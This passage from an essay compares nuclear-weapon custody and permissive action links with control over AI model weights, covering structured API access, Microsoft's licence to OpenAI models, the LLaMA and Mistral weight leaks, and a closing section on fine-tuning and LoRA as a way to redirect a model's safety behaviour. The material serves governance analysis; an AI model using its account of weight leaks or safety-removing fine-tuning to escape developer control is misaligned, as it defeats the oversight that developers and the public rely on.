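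| Option | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
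| 4 | Option 3, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Option 4, plus the American weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

None of this was expensive. If option 3 covered the 1,580 or so warheads for allied forces, it cost roughly $6,500 per warhead. Wiesner concluded that cost and technology need not decide the matter, and that Kennedy could choose according to his objective.

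Kennedy chose option 5, which cost more than twice as much as option 3 because it also put locks on weapons held by American troops. Nobody thought that those weapons raised a problem under the Atomic Energy Act. The extra spending makes sense if Kennedy wanted to prevent unauthorised use by anyone, including Americans. It may also have had a diplomatic purpose, because the allies would have taken locks on their weapons alone as a sign that Washington distrusted them in particular. He ordered McNamara to consult the State Department on the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

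The members of Congress who had asked for locks thought Kennedy's order went too far. After the 1960 inspection, Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, to protect against seizure of the weapons or a coup in the host country. Holifield said in September that the order went "a little bit further than we had anticipated", because locks might get in the way on American ships and in other places where no foreigner could reach the weapons. He also objected to treating all NATO allies alike. In his view, giving one ally a weapon created no duty to give it to the rest, and the Act required the government to judge each country on its merits.

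### Who has the code

Control of a locked weapon depends on who is given the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If circumstances required, the American custodial officer could have the code himself, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as if it had no lock.

If only a distant headquarters knows the code, a German squadron that overpowers its American guard still cannot set off the bomb, and the guard couldn't help even if he wanted to. If the guard carries the code, the squadron needs only to search or threaten him, and the situation is much as the inspectors found it in 1960. An inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell the two cases apart, because the bomb and the lock are identical in both. A headquarters that uses a different code for each group of weapons can also release some and keep the others locked.

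Bruce Blair, a launch officer for the American Minuteman intercontinental missile in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the locks on those missiles failed for years to provide the control they were meant to provide.

### The objection from the armed forces

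The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer that September, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about to succeed Norstad as NATO's supreme commander. He accepted that locks were useful against foreign misuse of the weapons, but he feared that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not fire. "We can be disarmed in effect," he told the committee, by a device rushed into service. Holifield had some sympathy, since the inspectors had visited one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that better communications would be working within months.

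Wiesner had already answered this objection. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. Getting the number to the troops was a matter of communication and management, and any channel that could carry an order to fire could also carry a number. He presumed that such a channel had to exist for there to be any control. In an emergency, commanders could send the numbers to the custodians early, which would restore the readiness of the existing system.

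Troops who receive no code have probably received no order either, and the lock is there to stop them firing without one. But this does not fully answer Lemnitzer's case, in which the president wants to fire and the message cannot get through. The only protection against that is to release the codes early, during a crisis, but Wiesner's third objective was to prevent unauthorised use in a crisis. The lock therefore did not remove the trade-off between positive and negative control that Betts describes, though it let the government shift between the two without moving the bombs. Commanders could keep the codes at a high level in peacetime and pass them down if war looked likely, whereas in 1960 the weapons on alert were loosely held every day.

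### From combination locks to coded switches

Wiesner regarded the first equipment as a stopgap. He recommended building an electronic lock into the circuitry of every future weapon, so that it could always be locked. He also recommended research into weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tampered with the lock. In March 1963 Kennedy gave the project the highest national priority. The device became known as the permissive action link, or PAL.

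The exact designs are secret, but published histories give the outline. A nuclear weapon goes off only if its conventional explosives detonate with precise timing around the nuclear material, which takes a strong electrical pulse from a part called the firing set. The PAL is a switch in the arming circuits that closes when someone enters the correct code. While the switch is open, the firing set cannot work. Someone who detonates the explosives another way will probably scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion, because modern American weapons are designed to make a nuclear explosion very unlikely in that case.

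The earliest locks had three-digit combinations, and the first generations of electromechanical switches took four digits. A thief who needed ten seconds per attempt could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, and on average would succeed in half that time. Later switches took six digits and limited the number of tries. After a few wrong codes the weapon locks itself, and specialists have to repair it. If a six-digit lock allowed five tries, a thief guessing at random would have a five-in-a-million chance of opening it. Designers then added the ability to use several codes, which makes selective release easier, and the most advanced PALs have 12-digit codes.

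A thief who cannot guess the code has to bypass the switch. Designers made this harder by burying the switch deep in the weapon, so that reaching it means taking apart a dangerous machine without damaging the parts that make it work. Some weapons also have a disabling feature that lets a custodian destroy critical components without causing a nuclear explosion. This brings the hardware closer to Wiesner's fourth objective. There is no reliable public figure for how long a well-equipped state would need to defeat a modern PAL, and governments have good reasons not to publish one. The state might not need to defeat the PAL at all, since it could take out the nuclear material and build its own weapon.

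Locks left the allies with less control over the weapons than they had under Eisenhower. During the same years, American diplomats promoted a multilateral force, a fleet of ships with crews from several NATO countries and jointly owned nuclear missiles. According to Betts, the plan failed over questions such as who would have authority to fire and whether each member would have a veto. If the United States kept its veto, the fleet could not reassure allies who feared that Washington would abandon them. An allied veto over the fleet also could not stop the United States from firing the rest of its arsenal. NATO settled for the arrangement it still has, in which the United States owns the weapons and controls the codes, and allies provide some of the aircraft.

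### The bombs in Europe now

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 American B61 bombs are at European bases. The bombs are no longer loaded on alert aircraft. They stay in underground vaults except during exercises and maintenance, and all of them have PALs. In a February 2022 factsheet, NATO describes the arrangement as sharing the alliance's deterrence mission and the political responsibility for it, and adds, "It is not the sharing of nuclear weapons." Betts agrees that American custody is now real. He writes that even if American units gave the bombs to allied squadrons in a near-war alert, the United States could still control their detonation through the PALs.

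The usual list of five host countries may be incomplete. *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds Britain. A nuclear transport plane flew from New Mexico to the American-run base at Lakenheath in England in July 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* casts doubt on whether bombs are there yet.

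The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 resembled the "colonels' revolution" that the inspectors had worried about in 1960. During the coup attempt, the Turkish authorities closed the airspace around Incirlik, the base with the American bombs, and cut off its outside electricity for about a week. They also arrested the Turkish general in command there, accusing him of taking part in the plot. No public evidence suggests that anyone tried to reach the bombs, but the episode shows that a host government can isolate an American garrison without firing a shot. If the isolation had lasted for months, the United States would have had to rely on the vaults, the locks and its own soldiers.

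### The host's power to refuse

Majnemer explains in *A Nuclear Veto?* that the United States alone now has positive control, because allies can deliver the bombs only after Washington has authorised their use and released them. Whether allies can block their use is less clear. NATO's policy requires approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Taken literally, this gives 31 governments a veto. In practice, most of them could only withhold help such as refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on enemy air defences, which the United States could supply itself.

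If a host country's own pilots would carry the bombs, its government can order them not to take off. A host government can also try to close its airspace or obstruct American aircraft on its bases. How well this works depends on whose crews would fly. In Italy, Italian crews would deliver the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi, and American crews would deliver the 20 to 30 at Aviano. An Italian order to stand down would ground the aircraft at Ghedi, but Italy would have to physically obstruct American forces to stop the aircraft at Aviano. The United States could also respond to a refusal by flying in its own aircraft or moving the bombs elsewhere. The American position is weaker at Incirlik, because Turkey does not allow the United States to keep the necessary aircraft there permanently.

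Several host countries negotiated written rights over the use of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Italy's 1962 agreement required the two governments to decide together on any use of the weapons stockpiled there. Of these weapons, only the Jupiter missiles had an Italian key as well as an American one, and the United States withdrew them in 1963. Canada's prime minister, Lester Pearson, had promised voters a Canadian finger "on the safety catch". He obtained a joint authorisation clause in 1963, but procedures agreed two years later let the American commander of the continent's air defences bypass Canada in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on North America. For Italy and Canada, as for the United States in 1960, written rights were stronger where the holder also had a key, a pilot or a runway.

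Hosts might well use their power to refuse. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed a nuclear response even to a Russian nuclear strike. The more likely a refusal seems, the less the bombs deter Russia. This puts the hosts at odds with Poland and the Baltic states, which are closer to Russia and care more about keeping the threat believable.

### The treaty, and the argument over allied control

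Locks also matter to the dispute over whether nuclear sharing breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NATO maintains that its arrangements comply fully because the United States keeps custody and control of the weapons. Russia's foreign ministry warned in July 2026 that NATO's nuclear missions undermine the non-proliferation system (Fenin, 2026, *Атомный призыв*, in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*). Moscow's objection has been harder to take at face value since March 2023, when Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus and defended the plan by saying the United States had long done the same in Europe.

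The PAL strengthens NATO's case for peacetime. A Dutch squadron that trains with inert bombs, cannot open the weapons vault and has no codes does not control nuclear weapons in any ordinary sense. In wartime, the Dutch pilot would take off with a live bomb and a valid code, so NATO could no longer cite the lock to rebut the charge of transfer. For wartime use, NATO still depends on the old American argument that the treaty ceases to apply once the decision to go to war has been made.

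The argument about allied control revived in 2025 and 2026, mainly because Europeans had begun to doubt the United States. Majnemer writes that the present system requires allies to trust Washington to protect their interests, honour its agreements on consultation and keep the weapons secure, and that Donald Trump's second administration has given them reason to doubt all three. Betts describes two opposite fears, that the United States will abandon an ally and that it will drag the ally into a nuclear war. He argues that sharing in its present form relieves neither, because the ally can't fire the shared weapons if Washington holds back and can't stop Washington from using the rest of its arsenal. He thinks sharing matters mostly as a symbol of solidarity.

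In a survey that Betts discusses, many members of South Korea's elite favoured "dual control" of American warheads carried by South Korean aircraft or missiles. If dual control means that either government can refuse to use the warheads, South Korea would still have no nuclear weapon it could use if the United States abandoned it. To address the fear of abandonment, South Korea would have to be able to fire without American consent, which no American government since Eisenhower's has wanted to allow.

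The latest European proposals would extend the system without changing who has the codes. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington was open to basing parts of its nuclear force in more countries, and that Poland and the Baltic states were interested in bases for American aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs. Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks, but no agreement was imminent, according to Höller's *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (2026). By August, Poland wanted a deeper role in NATO's deterrence but no B61s stored on its soil, according to Spider's Web's *Co z amerykańską bronią jądrową w Polsce?* (2026).

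A country that provided only runways for American aircraft would have little say in whether they took off with nuclear weapons. It could close the runway, as Italy could at Aviano, but it would have no code or pilot to withhold. This may not trouble the Polish government, which worries more that the United States would do too little than that it would do too much.

### Ukraine, 1991 to 1994

Unlike NATO's hosts, which have American weapons on their soil by agreement, Ukraine acquired its weapons when the Soviet Union, which owned them, broke up in December 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads were then in Ukraine, on 176 intercontinental missiles and in stores for long-range bombers. Counted by warheads alone, this made Ukraine the world's third-largest nuclear power. The Soviet army's smaller battlefield weapons were there too, but the military moved them to Russia by May 1992.

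Ukraine soon had almost every outward sign of control over the strategic weapons. The silos were on its territory, and in 1992 it began administering the missile forces and asked their officers to swear loyalty to it. In July 1993 its parliament declared that the country owned the weapons. But Ukraine could not launch them, because the codes and communications system that could unlock the missiles stayed under Moscow's control. An agreement among the former Soviet republics required Russia's president to obtain Ukraine's consent before any use of the weapons, and Ukrainian leaders also wanted a technical means to block a launch.

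Ukraine claimed to own the nuclear weapons on its territory and surrounded them with its own soldiers, but it could not use them, while the government in Moscow could send the launch codes. This was nearly the reverse of the German airfield in 1960, where the pilots had working bombs that belonged to another country. Moscow's control was incomplete, though, because Ukraine could have refused entry to Russian technicians or sent troops into the silos.

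The locks delayed Ukraine from gaining control of the weapons, but might not have stopped it permanently. Ukraine had engineers and factories that had built Soviet missiles and guidance systems, and estimates of how long it would have needed ranged from several months to about a year and a half. Besides getting past the codes, it would have had to retarget the missiles, which were aimed at the United States rather than Russia, and maintain the warheads, which needed regular servicing that only Russian plants could provide. The bombers' cruise missiles might have been easier to adapt. Nobody outside Ukraine can be sure how far its engineers could have got, because the government negotiated instead. It agreed in January 1994 to give up the warheads, received security assurances in Budapest that December, and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

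Legal ownership still helped Ukraine in those negotiations. Ukraine received compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and American officials took its claims seriously partly because it might in time have gained control of the weapons it possessed. Ownership and location gave Ukraine a bargaining position and the chance to work on the locks, but no weapon that it could fire in 1992.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

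In mid-2023 Russia and Belarus announced the deployment of Russian tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, and the two armies held joint exercises in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Belarus has aircraft and short-range missiles that can reportedly deliver such weapons, so this part of the arrangement resembles NATO's. It is uncertain whether any warheads are in Belarus. iSANS, a research group critical of the government in Minsk, found no evidence of them there in *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2*.

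The training has nonetheless become more elaborate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes how Russian and Belarusian troops practised delivering mock warheads to Belarusian missile units in May 2026. Russia's use of mock warheads proves little about wartime control, since NATO allies also train without live bombs. Outsiders do not know what locks the Russian weapons have or when Russian custodians would hand them over.

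More is known about the Oreshnik, a newer Russian missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. President Alexander Lukashenko announced that it had gone on combat duty in Belarus in December 2025. There is little evidence of the launchers. Taranov (2026) studied the official video of the ceremony in *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control* and found a Russian officer in charge, three Russian flags to one Belarusian flag, and support vehicles but no launchers. He concludes that the unit answers to the command of Russia's strategic missile forces, and that Belarusian troops provide security and logistics. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) also judges that Russia will keep full control.

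Belarusian leaders have suggested otherwise. When the defence minister claimed that Belarus could choose the missile's targets itself, the Russian state news agency TASS withdrew the report as "erroneous". Here the host overstates its control, whereas in the Eisenhower years the owner of the weapons did. Taranov thinks this could be dangerous for Belarus, which would share the blame for a strike and might suffer the first retaliation for a launch it could not have ordered.

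Lukashenko may still be able to influence whether the missiles stay. He told the French magazine *Le Point* in November 2026 that he did not rule out their removal if it helped to bring peace, according to *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026), from the opposition outlet Charter 97. Kommersant's *Лукашенко допустил вывоз из Белоруссии ракет, способных нести ядерное оружие* (2026) adds his condition that the West not move weapons closer to Russia's borders. A host's consent to a base matters even where the host has no part in the decision to fire. How much it matters in Belarus depends on whether Lukashenko could refuse Putin, which he has not publicly tried to do.

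### Four predictions

The nuclear record supports four predictions about a thing that one party owns and another holds.

Legal ownership of a nuclear weapon is a poor guide to who can use it. The United States has always owned the shared weapons in Europe, but an allied squadron on alert could do far more with them in 1960 than it can today. Ukraine's parliament claimed ownership of the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1993 but did not gain the power to launch them.

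One of the four predictions is that whoever holds a complete, unlocked item can use it. This prediction rests more on reasoning from the hardware than the other three do, because no ally ever took an American bomb and tried to use it. It fits what the inspectors reported, and Kennedy believed it firmly enough to order locks for every American nuclear weapon with NATO commands. The holder must also have whatever is needed to operate the item. A bomb is less useful to a holder without an aircraft, as is a warhead whose maintenance depends on a foreign factory.

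A lock works better against insiders and military units than against a determined holder with time to defeat it. A disturbed guard or a rebellious squadron has few tools and only hours before the owner responds, while a government that has taken over a base may have months and its own weapons laboratories. Wiesner made this distinction in 1962, and the estimates for Ukraine were consistent with it, though better locks and disabling features have since made an attack harder. The same distinction should also apply to encrypted weights on a partner's own computers, which the partner may have for years.

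A lock controls whether a bomb will work, but not where the pilot drops it. Once an allied aircraft has left with an unlocked weapon, the United States depends on the pilot's orders and training, and on his government's good faith. The same would be true of an American pilot, which may be one reason Kennedy wanted locks on American weapons too. Commanders can delay unlocking weapons or unlock only a few, but they cannot use the lock to approve one target and forbid another.

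## The first licences for AI models and the leaks that followed, from 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce fake news. It then released bigger versions one at a time, and the full model in November. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to control how people used the model, because the smaller versions were worse at all writing, not just fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could retrain it. He preferred how OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. Customers could use it only through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back.

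### The case for hosted access

Shevlane called this approach "structured access" and divided it into two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. A developer who doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, but turning away customers who want a diagnosis tool would be simpler. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane's precedent was the laboratories that print DNA to order, which can screen each order for dangerous sequences because the customer never operates the machine.

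OpenAI generally allowed customers to use GPT-3 for harmless tasks such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also discouraged them from building open-ended chatbots, though one that answered only maths questions would probably have been acceptable. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could enforce these rules and later change its mind about them. In November 2022 it launched an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT.

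Shevlane thought that controlling copies on users' own machines was "an uphill struggle". A developer could issue licence keys that expire, or build a model that stops working properly if someone alters the weights, but the developer could not watch what users did. It could also give the model only to chosen recipients, but he warned that nothing guaranteed they would keep it to themselves.

Structured access can be criticised for concentrating power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that publishing weights lets each user do as they like but gives them no say in what others do, and that governments could set the rules for access. He also doubted that the powerless would gain most from free copies since, for example, the police still make the arrests when handcuffs become widely available. The criticism still has some force because a government can use a company's central control for its own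 purposes, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

Shevlane's theory of structured access, published in 2022, does not cover licences. By then, OpenAI had already licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which wanted much more than access through an API.

### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It then built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use in training models. In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products, while OpenAI (2020) assured API users that nothing would change for them. API customers needed OpenAI's approval to build an app around GPT-3, and OpenAI could cut off the app's access. Microsoft, by contrast, could build the model itself into its products, and *MIT Technology Review* reported that Microsoft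 alone would have the underlying code.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023, in a story summarised by Lokmat Times, that only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. Engineers on other teams were in much the same position as outside customers. Far fewer employees could therefore have leaked or altered a model than worked with one.

A partner can do more with weights if it also understands how the developer made them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google. More than one of these partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code. One company described employees embedded with its partner as "the primary vehicle"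 for passing on technical knowledge. The FTC blacked out the names, so this may not refer to Microsoft. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft also had the people, computers and data to do it. Microsoft was better placed than Ukraine in 1992, which had warheads that only Russian plants could service, because Microsoft owned the data centres in which OpenAI trained its models.

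The two companies have rewritten their terms twice since the start of 2025. Some terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products last until | 2030 | 2032, including models made after AGI | 2032 |
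| Exclusive licence | Yes | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Clouds on which OpenAI may sell its API | Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Azure, except for US national security customers | Any, but products normally come to Azure first |
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until | 2030 | Experts verify AGI | 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft (2025) described the terms of January 2025 as covering both OpenAI's models and its infrastructure. In October OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft held about 27 per cent. OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms in more detail, and they separate "research IP" from everything else. Research IP consists of confidential methods for developing models and includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached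 AGI. For other models, Microsoft keeps its rights to the architecture, the weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Fortune (2025) reported that some models' weights would be off limits to Microsoft, but OpenAI's text supports this only for models intended for research or internal use, and only after Microsoft's rights to research IP end.

Microsoft may also change the models. Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that Microsoft would fine-tune OpenAI's GPT models and do "some mid-training runs" on them. Mid-training is large-scale further training before the final fine-tuning, and it can add knowledge and skills as well as change a model's manner. When asked whether designs for consumer hardware were the only OpenAI technology Microsoft lacked, Nadella answered, "That's it." The October terms limited the computing power Microsoft could put into a model if it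 used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, but the limit was well above what anyone then used to train a leading model.

The amendment of April 2026 was mostly about sales. Between the previous deal and this one, a joint statement on Microsoft's blog had said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and that Azure would handle any ordinary API calls to OpenAI's models that came from OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon. Microsoft (2026) then announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could serve customers on any cloud. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). Microsoft lost control over where OpenAI's models were sold, but the announced changes did not reduce its ability to run or change them.

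OpenAI has little power to stop Microsoft from using the models. Before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and a declaration might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI early for this reason. The October deal gave the final say to the expert panel and extended Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI. A declaration could have changed only Microsoft's rights, and the weights would have stayed on Microsoft's machines until Microsoft deleted them.

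### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure for deciding together when to release a model. Microsoft says in an account of its safety policies that a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021, reviews powerful models before their first release or wider deployment. On paper, this somewhat resembled the dual-key control used in nuclear sharing.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine on users in India. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, and the board had not approved the test. In early 2023, after it emerged that testers had complained about a hostile Bing chatbot called Sydney, Microsoft said that the tests in India had used earlier models, Semafor reported. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there without the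 board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand.

OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never told the company's board about the test. He had also told the board that the joint committee had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one.

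At a Thor missile site, Britain and the United States each had a physical key, at least when the officers followed the rules. The Deployment Safety Board had only a procedure, which Microsoft could skip because it had the model and the servers. The case is fairly mild. The test seems to have been small, and the board might have approved it if asked. The published accounts also don't show whether senior managers chose to avoid the review or a product team never requested one. Still, a licensed partner tested an unreleased model on the public without the agreed review, and OpenAI, which owned the model, did not prevent it.

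### LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved individually, which made access more restricted than for GPT-2 but less restricted than for GPT-3. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, barred recipients from transferring their rights, and ruled out military use and surveillance.

About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to save the company bandwidth. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who may have been a legitimate researcher or someone approved by mistake.

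Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but that it would keep giving the models to researchers. It also sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the weights or helped people download them. Websites usually remove a file after receiving such a notice, but this does nothing about copies on thousands of private computers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, because the training program produces the numbers and people write only the program.

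The leak quickly let more people use LLaMA. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Others fine-tuned the models and shared the results. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta, criticising its safeguards as minimal and warning of spam, fraud and malware. The damage is uncertain because it would be hard to trace a wave of spam to one model. Meta was evidently not deterred. In July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including commercially.

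### Mistral's early-access customer

The French company Mistral lost control of a model through a paying customer. On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered to the public only as a hosted service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on social media that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model quickly by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start work with a few selected customers.

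Mistral has not published its contract with the customer, but Mensch's description of the upload as a leak implies that the customer had no right to share the model. The contract bound the company, but a single employee was still able to leak the model. The employee resembles the lone individual whom the congressional inspectors worried about in 1960, though the employee seems to have acted out of enthusiasm.

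Someone had quantised the leaked files, rounding the weights to make them smaller and easier to run. The files also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which copy a leak came from. A developer can use a watermark to work out whom to confront, and a customer who knows about it has a reason to police its own staff, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Mistral did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch commented there that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Users converted the rounded weights back into a standard format and merged them with other models. Mensch called the model "old" and said that Mistral had made good progress since. In February the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large.

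### The objection from copying

After the first week of March 2023, nobody could tell Meta how many copies of LLaMA existed, whereas in 1962 the Pentagon could tell Kennedy how many warheads it was sending to allied forces, and he could order a lock for each. Some critics think this difference ruins the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that technical knowledge and trained models can spread in a way that nuclear weapons cannot. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, so a few governments can control who gets them. AI has no such ingredient. The nearest equivalent is computing power, and they cite large-scale smuggling of advanced chips as evidence that governments struggle to control even that. Companies also have a commercial reason to get their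 models to as many customers as possible.

They also argue that a warhead is a weapon, whereas a model is a general-purpose technology that may help with a bank's correspondence, a drug trial or a fraud. They add that having even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is.

Horowitz and Kahn argue against an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and against the idea that governments can keep models from spreading. A comparison of custody arrangements doesn't depend on either, because it concerns who has operational control, which is worth knowing even when the object can be copied.

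The leaks support this reply on the question of who could act. LLaMA's licence did not change between the last week of February 2023 and the second week of March, but by then far more people could run and alter the model without Meta's help, because they had the file. OpenAI had far more customers for its GPT-3 API than Meta had approved researchers, but no API customer is known to have leaked the model's weights, because the API never gave them out. Both cases are consistent with the view that access predicts what people can do with a model better than the terms of use do.

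It is harder to say how often partners who can leak a model will do so. Two famous cases are a poor basis for an estimate, because leaks make news more often than careful custody does. Microsoft has had OpenAI's weights for years, and no leak from it has come to light. But Microsoft also had billions of dollars invested in OpenAI, which gave it a strong reason to protect the models, whereas an anonymous researcher on Meta's list had little to lose.

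Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger argument about the consequences of a mistake. The United States could lock or withdraw weapons that it had at first guarded too loosely. Meta could do neither with LLaMA. It could put better safeguards on the next model, but every copy of the old one would keep working. Of the four predictions from the nuclear record, the one about complete, unlocked items therefore holds for weights, but a holder of weights can also give the same power to any number of strangers without losing it. The developer can then no longer tell from its list of licensed partners who can misuse the model.

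The variety of uses also weakens the comparison, though less severely. The worst outcome is roughly clear when a squadron can detonate a bomb, but the harm from a company running a model without restriction depends on what the model can do and what the company wants from it. LLaMA in 2023 could write passable spam but was of little use for anything that would alarm a defence ministry. An unrestricted copy of a leading model from 2026 would be far more dangerous in the same hands.

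A developer can benefit when a leaked model goes out of date. Mistral could take its leak lightly partly because it had a better model almost ready. But a newer model makes the leaked one less valuable only to people who can choose between them. A fraudster banned from every hosted service would still want the old one, because it would write fraudulent emails as well as before.

Computing power also limits who can use a leaked model, at least at first. If one of the largest models leaked, anyone could store the file, but only companies, governments and others who could buy or rent enough chips could run it at full size. That group would be larger than any list of licensed partners, and it would keep growing as chips got cheaper and software improved.

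## Fine-tuning as a way to redirect a model, 2023 to 2026

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it as well as run it. Microsoft does this under its licence, and outsiders did it with LLaMA after the leak. In 2023 OpenAI also began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they could change how the model behaved without receiving its weights or having access to the machines it ran on.

### How fine-tuning works

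Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that the answers somebody wants become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights. Each training example i consists of general instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ, and p is the probability the changed model gives that answer. The penalty, −log p, is about 0.1 when the desired answer has a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the penalty for a batch of examples.

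Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred customised versions would take up 35 terabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains and stores far fewer weights. Most of a model's weights are in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, unchanged and trains a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then calculates with W + BA. B starts as all zeros, so at first the correction changes nothing.

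A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the software trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, or about 0.4 per cent. The correction can then combine only 16 patterns of change, but that is often enough. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, and that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better in their tests.

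In one GPT-3 set-up, the trained correction, known as an adapter, took up 35 megabytes. An adapter is useless without the original model. Someone who has both can permanently add the adapter's correction, BA, to the original weights, W, and get an altered model that runs as fast as the old one.

### Who sees the training

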